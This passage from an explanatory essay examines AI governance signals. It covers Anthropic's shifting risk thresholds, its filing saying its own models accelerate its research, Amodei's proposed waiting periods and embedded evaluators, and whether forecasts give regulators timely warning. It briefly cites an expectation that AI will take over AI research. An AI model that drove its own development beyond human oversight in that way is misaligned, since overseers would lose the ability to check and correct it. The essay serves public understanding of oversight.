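The same release showed how a company can change its own rules. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define risk level 4 before it reached level 3. It now had a level 3 model, but its policy lacked the full definition. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4, but Obsolete noted that it lacked the detailed "warning sign" tests in the original promise. Anthropic had published the change in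 a marked-up document on its website, but no outsider had to approve it.

By 2026 the policy also had a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, which is met if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

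This uses a forecast as a trigger, which hardly anyone has tried for advanced AI. A company that takes expected acceleration into account can start work on its safeguards before it needs them, which avoids the delay that Abaluck sees in plans tied to what AI can already do.

But Anthropic is both the forecaster and the party that has to act. In Bangladesh, the Red Crescent checked someone else's river forecast against a number fixed in advance. Anthropic made the forecast, decided what counted as dramatic and chose when to announce the result. Its statement gives no probability or date, so nobody can score it as they could a Metaculus forecast. The statement does carry some weight because it appeared in a securities filing, where misleading statements can expose companies to legal claims.

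Anthropic and Cotra could both be right about the current models. METR's range began at 1.3, and causes other than AI had contributed to the acceleration. The choice between "observed" and "expected" still matters to outsiders, because an observation would mean the safeguards were already due.

Under the design Obsolete described, a company that meets a threshold must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model, and the company judges whether they are adequate. This requirement would do little about accelerated research, because METR linked the acceleration to unreleased models. Anthropic may have added stricter duties for this threshold since then. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that the company would soon report where it stood against the policy and what new safety measures it was taking.

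### A delay that needs no date

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline of possible legislation as the second part of a September essay that called for slower progress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main proposals. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.

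The waiting period has an unusually simple trigger, because it would start whenever a company finished a powerful model. Legislators who disagree by twenty years about when AGI will arrive could still vote for it. Someone would have to define "powerful", and an inspector would have to check that the company was not using the model during the wait.

Anthropic had begun a smaller version of this on its own. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay proactive, which suggests that the threshold announced three weeks earlier had not triggered it.

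The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If the models finished a month or two apart, a 14-day wait would take up a quarter to a half of the time between them. A 90-day wait might not have ended before the next model was ready, so applying it to all three would have changed how the company worked.

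Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar replied that the country needed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and pointed to a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders. The American Conservative had criticized the September essay for the opposite reason, arguing that regulation to slow the field would create a cartel because large companies could afford to comply but new ones could not. Both criticisms point to a problem with relying on an insider's alarm. Amodei knows far more than a Metaculus user about how fast AI is improving, but he also runs a company that the rules would affect, so people can reasonably suspect him of asking for too little or too much regulation.

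### Early warnings and believable ones

| Signal | Lead time | Clarity | Who can see the evidence | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus date | Years | One number, for a test people dispute | Anyone | None |
| Company threshold | None if it needs a finished model, longer if it counts expected ones | The company interprets its own wording | The company and the evaluators it admits | Safeguards |
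| Evaluator's report | Can cover models months before their release | An estimate with a wide range | The evaluator, while the public gets an edited version | None |
| Employees' letter | Unstated | A clear request without a date | Employees, while the public sees only the names | None yet, only a request to government |
| Proposed waiting period | Needs no warning | A fixed number of days, once "powerful" has a definition | Embedded evaluators | A delay of 60 to 90 days |

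The people behind these signals do not seem to have relied on forecasting platforms. The employees' statement cites none. METR's summary of its findings and the AI Futures Project's summary of its reasons don't mention any, nor do the accounts of Amodei's outline in Common Dreams and La Nación. The same was true in 2023, but this time those who raised the alarm worked at the companies or had seen their data, so they had little need of a public estimate.

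People outside the companies did need an alarm, and the forecasts gave them a much earlier one. The Metaculus median for general AI first came within ten years in spring 2023, about three and a half years before METR's report. If a government had started setting up a regulator then and needed three years to do it, it would have finished in spring 2026, in time to demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November. A government that waited for METR's report would finish in late 2029, about two years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have taken over AI research.

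The forecast would not have helped that regulator decide which company to visit or what to look for. In early 2023 hardly anyone could have predicted that the important figure in 2026 would be the share of Anthropic's progress due to its own models. An inspector based at the company is much more likely to notice something like that than 1,900 forecasters who have never been inside.
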